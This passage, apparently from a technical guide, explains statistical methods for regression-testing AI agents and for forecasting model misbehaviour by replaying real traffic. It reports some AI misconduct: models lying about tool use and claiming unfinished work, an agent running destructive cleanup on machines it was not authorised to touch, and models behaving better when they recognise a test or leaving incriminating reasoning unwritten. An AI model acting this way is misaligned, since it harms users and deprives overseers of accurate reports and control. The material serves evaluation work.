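Here $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the standard deviations of the old and new versions' scores across tasks, and $r$ is the correlation between those scores, which is high when both versions score low on the same tasks. If the two standard deviations are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance and therefore the number of tasks needed. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half. In the shop's 400 cases, pairing cuts the variance by 55%. Two versions of one agent often succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the reduction is likely to be large.

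### Why repeating one task reveals little about others

If the shop runs the broken-mug complaint 180 times with each version, it learns a lot about broken mugs. It learns almost nothing about late parcels. Miller separates these two kinds of uncertainty. With $n$ tasks and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{V_{\text{tasks}} + V_{\text{runs}}/K}{n}$$

where $V_{\text{tasks}}$ measures how much difficulty differs between tasks and $V_{\text{runs}}$ how much results differ between runs of one task. More repeats shrink only the second term.

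Suppose the agent's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. Then $V_{\text{tasks}}$ is 1/12 and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is 1/6. Running 400 tasks once each gives a standard error, the typical size of the random error, of 2.5 points. Running 40 tasks ten times each also takes 400 runs but gives a standard error of 5 points. If the shop treated these repeated runs as independent, it would calculate a standard error of 2.5 points, half the true value.

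In a paired comparison, the first term becomes the variation between tasks in how much each one changed. Repeating a few tasks many times is therefore adequate if an update makes every task slightly worse, but a poor choice if the update breaks only refund requests in German, because the chosen tasks may not include any.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports many runs of coding agents on a single task. It estimates that detecting a model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each model, and that distinguishing the agents from one another would take 39 to 113. But the gains from the agents' programs were two thirds smaller on data from a later year than the one they had been tuned on, which more runs on the original year would not have revealed.

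Closely related tasks cause a similar problem. Ten translations of one complaint are not independent of each other. On a set of maths problems translated into several languages, Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points when he grouped the translations of each problem, and 0.86 when he treated them as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles rewordings by resampling whole questions, which keeps all versions of a question together. It cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

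### Pass, fail and inconclusive

*AgentAssay* adds a third verdict, inconclusive, for tests with too few runs to justify a pass or a fail. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate, using a method whose intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

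Suppose an agent must pass at least 85% of its runs, and it passes 90%. After 50 runs the interval is roughly 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the result is inconclusive. After 200 runs the interval is about 85.1% to 93.4%, so the agent meets the requirement. *AgentAssay* sends inconclusive results to a person, who can order more runs or accept the risk.

Its rule for comparing two versions is weaker. A version fails only if the observed drop is statistically significant and at least as large as the smallest drop worth detecting. If that threshold is 10 points and the true drop is exactly 10, the observed drop will be smaller than 10 about half the time. The rule therefore catches only about half of such regressions, however many runs are used, although the paper claims the full planned power.

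The rule also passes a version when a sufficiently large test finds no significant fall in the pass rate, but this doesn't show that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version passes 46 of 50 runs and the new one 43. The difference isn't significant, but the 95% interval for the change in pass rate runs from an 18-point fall to a 6-point rise. A team that released the new version on this evidence could be releasing a much worse agent.

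A non-inferiority test addresses this by reversing the burden of proof. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets it out, the starting assumption is that the new version is unacceptably worse, and the data have to rule this out. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the steps:

1. Before testing, set a margin, the largest fall that would be acceptable.
2. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the new rate minus the old one.
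3. Accept the new version as no worse only if the whole interval lies above minus the margin.

If 12 of 400 paired cases pass only on the old version and 10 pass only on the new one, the new version's pass rate is half a point lower, with an interval from −2.8 to +1.8 points. With a margin of 3 points, the new version is non-inferior because the interval lies above −3. Equivalence is a stricter claim that also requires the interval to lie below +3, as it does here.

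A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which gives models the same puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points and the margin was 10. Whether 4.8 points is small enough depends on the use, so testers have to justify the margin before seeing the results. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a system built on GPT-5.3-chat was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within the planned margin of 5 points, but equivalent to Claude Opus 4.6 only within 7 points. If the margin had been changed to 7 points afterwards, the second comparison would have passed too.

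These tests also apply to the models that grade an agent's work. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates to models that score essays. None of the new versions proved equivalent to its predecessor in agreement with the reference scores. Agreement clearly improved in two updates and clearly worsened in two, and the fifth result was inconclusive.

### Stopping a test early

Agent runs cost money, so a team will want to stop testing once the answer seems clear. With an ordinary significance test, this raises the false-alarm rate. A 5% test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the team checks the result once, after a fixed number of runs. Each extra check is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result, and a team that stops at the first one won't see the difference shrink with more runs. Checking five times at evenly spaced points raises the false-alarm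 rate of a two-sided 5% test to about 14%.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows a check after every run. It keeps a running total of the evidence for the lower pass rate over the higher one. For the shop's choice between 93% and 83%, it works as follows:

1. Start the total at zero.
2. After a pass, add ln(0.83/0.93), which is −0.114. After a failure, add ln(0.17/0.07), which is +0.887. Failures count for more because they are much rarer in a healthy agent.
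3. If the total reaches ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89, stop and fail the version.
4. If the total reaches ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, stop and pass it.
5. Otherwise, run another test.

The two limits come from the chosen 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power. The test ends with a fail after four failures in a row, or with a pass after 20 passes in a row. One failure along the way delays the pass to run 29.

By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 46 runs on average if the true rate is 93% and 42 if it is 83%, compared with 82 for the fixed test. The average is highest, at about 64 runs, when the true rate is near 89%, and some tests will continue well past 82 runs. The shop should set a maximum number of runs in advance and treat any test that reaches it as inconclusive.

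This version of the test treats the old rate as known. When the shop has to estimate both rates, it can use e-values, which *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains as betting. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the new version is worse, at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. If nothing has changed, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The shop can therefore raise an alarm at $20 and keep its false-alarm rate at or below 5%. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that this holds whatever the reason for stopping, including running out of budget. The shop could bet on the cases where the two versions disagree, since an unchanged agent should win half of them.

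A release test ends in a decision, whereas live monitoring continues indefinitely and needs alarms designed for that purpose.

### Testing many slices and checks

If the shop tests 20 independent slices at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even when nothing has changed. Holm's correction reduces that chance to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

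Holm's correction makes a drop harder to confirm, such as the fall in German refund requests from 18 passes out of 20 to 11. Even if the new version failed seven cases that the old one passed and fixed none, the one-sided p-value is 0.8%. That would meet the usual 5% level if this were the only test, but Holm's first limit for 20 slices is 0.25%. Meeting that limit with the same power takes about twice as many runs. Instead, the shop can treat the German result as a lead and write new German cases. If it tests only that slice on the new cases, the 5% level applies.

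The correction has to cover every comparison the shop made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies it to all pairs so that users can't correct only the ones they choose to report. The library also offers the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. This method is better when staff are looking for leads and have time to check a few false ones.

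A change spread thinly over many measures can go undetected after correction for multiple comparisons. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested whether the model served as GPT-4.1 changed over one year in how it treated founders from different backgrounds. None of the nine comparisons, tested across founders' names, was significant after Holm's correction. A joint test of all nine gave a p-value of 0.5%, which is good evidence that something had changed but doesn't identify which comparison.

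Rules that the agent must never break do not need this correction, because a single violation fails the version. If no trace contains a violation, the shop still has to work out how common violations could be.

### Behavioural fingerprints

A pass rate ignores most of what a trace records. Suppose both versions of the support agent pass 93% of their tests, but the new one takes a different route:

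| Average per run | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookups | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Help-page searches | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The new version consults individual orders less and general policy more. Customers in the tests still get the right refunds, but a customer whose order has unusual terms might not.

To detect this kind of change, *AgentAssay* turns each trace into a vector, a list of numbers that it calls a behavioural fingerprint. The numbers include how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors and what the run cost. Hotelling's T-squared test then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions:

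$$T^2 = \frac{n_0 n_1}{n_0+n_1}\,(\bar f_0-\bar f_1)^{\top} S^{-1} (\bar f_0-\bar f_1)$$

Here $\bar f_0$ and $\bar f_1$ are the average vectors, $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of traces, and $S$ describes how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. A difference counts for more when it is unusual given these patterns.

Suppose the shop has 50 traces of each version, both features have a standard deviation of 0.8, and their correlation is 0.6 because complicated cases need more of both. Tested separately, each change has a two-sided p-value of about 6%. Tested together, they give a T-squared of 17.6, far above the 5% limit of 6.2. The joint result is stronger because lookups and searches normally rise and fall together, so chance would rarely raise one and lower the other by this much. The joint test also removes the need to correct for testing each feature separately.

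The result does not show whether the change is harmful, since a harmless change in reply length could cause an alarm. Because the test compares averages, it will probably miss something the agent does once in 200 runs. The test also depends on which features the fingerprint contains. The fingerprint in *AgentAssay* omits tool arguments and the order of calls, so the shop still needs direct checks for both.

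### How strong the AgentAssay results are

Varun Pratap Bhardwaj, the sole author of *AgentAssay*, published an evaluation of his own method in March 2026. It covers five models and three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and programming) with 7,605 trials. Four of the models took part in the main comparison:

| Method | Average new runs | Reported detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size pass/fail test | 100 | 0% |
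| Sequential pass/fail test | 22 | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | 86% |
| Full system, using stored traces | 0 | 94% |

Bhardwaj did not introduce any regressions, so the 86% against 0% is not decisive evidence for fingerprints. He describes experiments with introduced regressions as still in preparation. The pass rate stayed at 100% throughout, so the pass/fail tests had no fall to detect. In the results section, he names no known change that the fingerprints should have found, so some of the 86% could be false alarms. The text accompanying the table gives different figures, 79% or 80% for fingerprints and 98% for the full system.

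The evidence would be much stronger with two additions. One is the kind of testing done in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which compares two samples from the same model, where any alarm must be false, and also tests known changes. The other is longer tasks, because the models in Bhardwaj's first set of experiments averaged between 106 and 561 tokens per run, while the programming agents that Bjarnason and colleagues studied averaged about 426,000.

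The 78% saving from sequential testing is calculated correctly, but for an easy case in which every run passes. Wald's total then falls by the same amount each time and always reaches the limit at the same run, so the paper reports 22 runs with no variation. An agent with a 93% pass rate would fail occasionally and need more runs. In the shop's example, the average saving is a little under half.

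The "100%" saving means that the full system made no new runs and analysed stored traces instead. Stored traces are enough to apply a new check to an old version's behaviour, but they can't show what a new version will do, because it has no traces yet. The paper acknowledges elsewhere that a regression test can reuse the old version's traces but needs live runs of the new one. In its worked example, a customer-support agent with 50 test scenarios, the full system reduces the cost of each check from $750 to $11.10, but this figure is projected from assumed savings, not measured.

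## Replaying real traffic before release

A regression suite can show that the shop's new agent handles German refund requests worse than the old one, but not how often customers will encounter failures. Awkward cases are far more common in the suite than in real traffic, and it includes only cases that someone thought of. Deployment simulation addresses both problems by replaying past user conversations through the new model before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested the method on ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which is the main evidence on how well it works.

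In the formula for the overall rate of an action, the method takes the contexts from the old version's traffic and the actions from the new version:

$$\hat{P}(a) = \sum_{c} P_{\text{old}}(c)\,P_{\text{new}}(a \mid c)$$

The estimate from replayed traffic is accurate if customers keep sending the same mix of requests and the new version behaves in the replay as it would in live use.

### The five steps

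1. Sample conversation openings. The developers pick users' messages at random from recent traffic, keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest. If a customer wrote three times about her mug and the draw picks her second message, the opening consists of her first message, the old agent's reply and her second message.
2. Generate the new model's next reply. The new model answers each opening under conditions as close as possible to live service. For an agent, the reply includes every tool call it makes before it answers.
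3. Audit the replies for new misbehaviour. An automated search looks for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developers' list.
4. Freeze the graders and estimate rates. A grader is a model with written instructions for recognising one behaviour. The developers fix these instructions, and the share of replies that the grader flags becomes the forecast. If it flags 12 replies out of 40,000, the forecast is 30 per 100,000.
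5. Check the forecast after release. The developers run the same graders on the new model's real traffic. They look at whether the list missed an important behaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast came.

Freezing the graders keeps the final check fair, since a change in a grader can look like a change in the agent.

Williams, Raymond and Carroll described an earlier form of the method, production evaluations, on OpenAI's research blog in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, this earlier research could predict whether a behaviour would become much more common. The later study uses a slightly refined version of the earlier research's categories of misaligned behaviour.

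### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done.

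They compared the forecasts with two methods that use fewer resources. One was OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was to assume each behaviour would occur at the same rate as in the previous deployment.

Nine categories of disallowed content had results for both the simulation and the difficult prompts. With three changes of model, that gives 27 cases in which each method could predict a rise or a fall:

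| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |

The simulation did much better on large changes than on small ones, where it was little better than a coin toss. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors on large changes concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they gave no prediction. This is a real weakness of a small set of selected prompts, but it means the gap between the two methods rests on few cases. The simulation was right and the prompts wrong in five of the 13 cases, and the reverse never happened. The exact McNemar test gives a one-sided p-value of 3% for this difference, which overstates the evidence because the same categories recur.

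Assuming the same rate as last time was a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate had changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers can't know in advance which categories will change that much, so they can't use the simulation only where it works best, but the baseline can't warn them that a rate will rise or fall.

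The individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from almost perfect to badly wrong. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

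In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for information. The forecast was that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, which was 21 times the forecast rate. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. With an error of that size, a true rate of 10 would be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, but reusing the old rates would probably give a high correlation too, because some categories are always far more common than others.

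There is little evidence that the audit can find new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in this traffic. Their audit would have found it before release, but they ran this test after release, and only on this one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found nothing new. Assuming the audit never misses a type of misbehaviour with at least ten examples, the researchers concluded that no new type occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies.

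The team registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly, but not entirely in advance. After the release they improved the replay, and they filed new forecasts on 20 April 2026, the day before any of them looked at the results. They later found two errors in the comparison figures, both favouring the simulation. After correction, the simulation still estimated rates better than the difficult prompts did, with a p-value of 0.047, but the team says readers should not treat this as confirmation.

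### Separating replay errors from changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from live service or because users have begun to send different things. Write $r(5.4)$ for the real rate of a behaviour in GPT-5.4, and $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for its rate when GPT-5.4 answers openings from GPT-5.2's traffic. The full error is then the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

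The first ratio after the equals sign compares GPT-5.4 in the replay with GPT-5.4 in live use, on openings from the same traffic, so it measures the error from the replay environment. The last ratio changes only the openings, keeping the model and the replay fixed, so it measures the effect of changed traffic. The two errors can cancel, so that if the replay halves a rate and the old traffic doubles it, the forecast will match the live rate.

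Most of the largest errors came from the replay environment. With a perfect replay, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging because developers can improve a replay but can't control what users ask.

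The shop can measure the replay's error before it has a new agent to test. It replays its current agent on that agent's recent conversations and compares the results with the log. Any difference beyond chance comes from the replay.

When replays have a consistent bias, comparing two replays is safer than comparing a replay with live traffic. For harassment, the replays gave rates of 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the actual rates were 56.0 and 63.4. A developer who compared the GPT-5.4 replay with GPT-5.2's actual rate would have expected a fall of about a third. A developer who compared the two replays would have expected almost no change, which is much closer to the actual rise of 13%.

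OpenAI now compares replays in this way. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), replays of GPT-5.5 on its own traffic were off by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The larger change in disallowed content between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was a forecast rise in sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so some of the changes it flagged may be due to chance.

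The same document shows how easily the last step can fail. OpenAI had changed its replay software so much since forecasting GPT-5.5's behaviour that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with what happened. A team that wants to learn from its forecasts should keep the old replay software and graders working until it has checked the forecasts.

Traffic also changes while a model is in service. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one deployment to the next. OpenAI was editing ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks, so not all of this variation came from users. The researchers sampled openings from long periods, but now think the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

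### Whether the model can recognise a test

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. Replaying real conversations should reduce this evaluation awareness, because real people wrote the messages for their own purposes.

Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete traces to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. They had another model search the written reasoning for statements that the conversation was an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. They also searched for metagaming, which *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the task's scenario, such as whether hidden checks will catch a shortcut.

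| Source of the traces | Detector's verdict was "test" | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for covert misbehaviour | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench programming problems | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of traces as tests in each of the six groups of traditional tests. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly ones in which users were trying out ChatGPT's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The shop could make its own test suite less recognisable by copying the spelling, length and untidiness of real complaints.

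The similar figures for real and replayed conversations are good evidence that replays look less like tests, but weaker evidence that a model could not tell the two apart. Nobody used the detector to distinguish them, and similar averages are expected anyway because both sets consist of the same kind of user messages.

Measures based on written reasoning have another weakness, because a model can think about oversight without writing it down. OpenAI tested its o3 model at different stages of training on a task that tempted it to falsify a log. From a late stage of capability training to the released model, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had acquired better motives or merely stopped writing about oversight.

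Newer models make this uncertainty more serious. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra voiced much more evaluation awareness than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that this limited what its tests of Astra could show. Replays may still help, since OpenAI found very little metagaming in replays of GPT-5.6 Sol and much more in some other tests. But the detailed comparison with real traffic used GPT-5.2, and developers need to repeat it for each new model.

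### Replaying an agent that uses tools

A chatbot's reply depends mainly on the conversation, which the log preserves. An agent's next step also depends on what its tools return. When the customer first complained about her mug, the old agent looked up the order and paid $18. The order now shows a refund, so a new agent with access to the live database would correctly refuse to pay. If the replay used logged tool results instead, it might have none to return when the new agent searched for her earlier orders. If the shop connected the replay to its real payment service, a faulty agent could send real money.

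*Chronicle* stops if the number of calls changes. OpenAI instead built a tool simulator, a language model that writes the result a tool would probably have returned. Williams and colleagues tested it on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, by the company's own staff. They gave the simulator:

- the original run, so that it could return the same result for the same call and reproduce problems such as a lost connection;
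- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where it could run commands that needed no outside access;
- a searchable database of tool calls and results from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

The simulator's realism was tested by showing GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and asking which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

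That result depends on the judge. The researchers improved the simulator's and judge's prompts in turn over eight rounds, and used only runs for which they had the complete code. In the GPT-5.6 system card tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated runs passed for real 42% of the time. A stronger judge may be better at noticing flaws, but the runs had also changed.

A realistic result can also be wrong. If the simulator returned a price of $24 for the $18 mug, the trace would look normal but the agent would refund too much. Checking whether a replay reproduces known rates of misbehaviour is therefore more useful. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's Codex runs with GPT-5.4 itself and reported that the rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars".

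In one case, live use also supported a forecast about agents. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed internal Codex runs and found that the new model took seriously harmful actions more often than GPT-5.5, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size. In one incident, a user allowed the agent to delete three named virtual machines. When it could not find them, it ran destructive cleanup on three others without asking. However, the evidence for the forecast is a single comparison among OpenAI's own staff. Some of the openings also came from runs of a nearly finished GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas a shop would usually have only the old agent's traffic.

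A drop in the number of flags is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If the graders relied on that reasoning, part of the drop could come from misbehaviour they no longer recognised.

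The shop has an advantage over OpenAI here because it owns most of the data its agent uses. It can restore a copy of its order database to its state just before each conversation and reuse the test payment service from its regression suite. It would need a simulator only for outside services it can't restore, such as the courier's tracking page.

### Privacy limits and public data

OpenAI's main study used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, employees' conversations, traffic from other companies' software and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. Software removed account details and identifying information before the tests, and OpenAI published only totals and comparisons. The forecasts therefore cover only the remaining conversations, and users who share their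 data may ask for different things from those who don't.

Removing personal details can also affect the results. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reported an apparent rise in fabricated facts but suspected that its removal software was causing false alarms. If the shop deleted every address, it could not test whether the agent reveals one customer's address to another. It could still run that test if it replaced each address with the same invented one in both the conversation and the test database.

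Outside researchers usually can't see private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

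Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. On WildChat messages, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often as in real use, although people wrote those messages before the behaviour existed. Grading without access to the model's reasoning, as an outsider would have to, raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

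Public chats also make it possible to compare models from different companies on the same inputs. Sheahan and Carroll gave the openings of 10,000 WildChat conversations to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores on Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two tests ranked them almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests might mostly measure ordinary quality, such as whether a model handles uncertainty well, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about serious misconduct.

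For the shop, WildChat would be a poor substitute because it contains no order lookups or refunds. A shop launching its first agent could start with past conversations between customers and human staff, though customers may write to a machine differently than they write to a person.

### What a replay can miss

A replay finds only behaviour that occurs in the sampled conversations. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, so the shop still needs targeted tests for rare and serious failures.

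Past traffic also contains no examples of uses that a new model makes possible. If the new support agent can examine photographs, customers will start sending pictures of broken mugs, and some will send pictures of mugs that aren't theirs. Replaying text complaints would not show how the agent handles these false photographs. Williams and colleagues warn that their results all come from one family of models and don't show that forecasts would remain accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. The shop could write new test cases for photographs and then release the agent to a small share of customers before the rest.

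The standard method also has the new agent write only one reply, in a conversation where the old agent wrote all the earlier ones. If the new agent gives way a little each time a customer insists, the damage may appear only after four or five of its own replies. OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but describes those experiments as preliminary. The experiments looked at average rates, so a shop worried about gradual concessions should still test some long conversations.

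Behaviour can also depend on features of live use that the replay lacks. OpenAI's work on metagaming raises the possibility that a model acts differently where it believes nobody is logging its actions. Temporary Chats could be such a setting, and privacy rules keep them out of the replay. A more ordinary example is Claude Code's idle-session bug, which appeared only after a user had been away for more than an hour. A replay that loads the saved conversation and immediately asks for the next reply would probably have missed it, even with thousands of interrupted sessions in the sample. The shop could reproduce such pauses by moving the test clock forward, but someone would first have to suspect that they mattered.

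## Testing for behaviour that appears only under certain conditions

A team that didn't suspect pauses were a problem could still have found Claude Code's idle-session bug by running more tests until one happened to include a long enough pause. Setting conditions deliberately takes far fewer tests, but it finds only faults that depend on conditions the team thought to test.

### Rare conditions and random tests

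Suppose the support agent refunds the wrong order when a customer has placed two orders for the same amount on the same day, which happens in 1 of 100,000 runs. If the shop draws test cases at random from its traffic, the chance that $n$ independent cases include this condition at least once is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Here $q$ is the share of runs in which the condition holds. With 10,000 cases, the shop has only a 9.5% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, and it needs about 300,000 cases to raise that chance to 95%. If the agent makes the mistake in only half of the runs where the condition holds, the shop needs about 600,000 cases to reach 95%.

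A test with no failures leaves a similar gap. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate $p$ is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 400 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.75%, and after 10,000 it could still be 0.03%. At 0.03%, a shop that handles a million requests a year would have 300 failures.

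The bound holds only for the distribution the shop sampled. If all 10,000 cases came from November, they provide no bound for January, when people return presents. The runs also have to be independent, so 100 runs of each of 100 tasks don't count as 10,000 independent runs. And the check has to recognise every failure. If it misses half, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

The shop needs far fewer runs if it sets the condition itself. It can create customers with two matching orders and run 300 such cases. If the agent never refunds the wrong order, its failure rate under this condition is probably below 1%. Since the condition holds in 1 of 100,000 runs, this failure would then occur in at most about one in 10 million runs. Random sampling would need 30 million clean runs to establish the same bound.

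### Covering combinations of conditions

Some faults need two or more conditions at once. The shop might list these:

| Condition | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Date | Ordinary weekday; last day of the returns period; a date next year |
| User | Customer; business buyer; shop employee |
| Tools | All working; no email; no refund tool; order lookup failing |
| Instructions | Current; shortened; with holiday rules added |
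| Run length | 1, 5, 20 or 50 earlier messages |

There are 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 4, or 432, combinations. One run of each isn't enough, because an agent may make a mistake only some of the time. If a fault appears in 10% of runs under the condition that triggers it, the shop needs 29 runs of each combination for a 95% chance of seeing it, or 12,528 runs in total.

If a fault depends on at most two conditions, the shop can find it with far fewer tests. Together, the tests must pair every value of each condition with every value of every other condition at least once. The list contains 115 such pairs, and each test covers ten because it sets five conditions. For example, one test might have a shop employee write on an ordinary weekday, with the email tool missing, the holiday rules added and 20 earlier messages. Tools and run length have four values each, which makes 16 pairs. Each test can cover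 only one of those 16, so the shop needs at least 16 tests, and 16 are enough here. Running each test 29 times makes 464 runs in total.

Covering every triple takes at least 48 tests (4 × 4 × 3), or 1,392 runs. The extra runs can be worthwhile because the 16 pairwise tests contain only a third of the combinations of tools, run length and user. If the agent overpaid only when a business buyer wrote after 50 messages while the order lookup was failing, the pairwise tests would probably miss it. The shop could cover triples for tests involving refunds and only pairs for the rest.

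An agent that passes every test may still behave differently at values the tests did not cover, such as 200 earlier messages in the conversation. Its behaviour can also depend on something the testers did not set, such as whether the conversation looks like a test.

### Matched pairs

When one of these tests fails, the cause is unclear because several conditions differ from the ordinary case. A matched pair isolates one condition. The shop runs the same request many times in two settings that differ only in, say, the type of user, and compares the action distributions. A simple measure of the difference is

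$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\,P(a \mid c_1)-P(a \mid c_2)\,\right|$$

Suppose an ordinary customer's complaint about a broken mug leads to a refund in 75% of runs, a request for a photograph in 20% and a refusal in 5%. For a business buyer, the figures are 60%, 25% and 15%. The differences are 15, 5 and 10 points, so $d$ is 15%. Two samples of 200 runs each would typically differ by about 4% even if the type of user had no effect, so a difference of 15% is good evidence that it does. The shop can measure that background variation directly by running the ordinary setting twice.

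As in a metamorphic test, the tester doesn't need to know the right action but does have to decide whether the agent's action should have changed. If the shop moves only the clock forward by a year, the returns period will have ended and the agent should refuse the return. To test the effect of the date alone, the shop has to move the order and delivery dates by the same amount.

A matched pair can't reveal a condition that nobody thought to change. It can also miss a fault that needs two conditions. For example, changing the date won't expose a fault that involves sending an email on a particular date if both settings lack the email tool. Building pairs from several of the 16 tests, instead of from one ordinary case, reduces this risk.

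### Detecting a planted date condition

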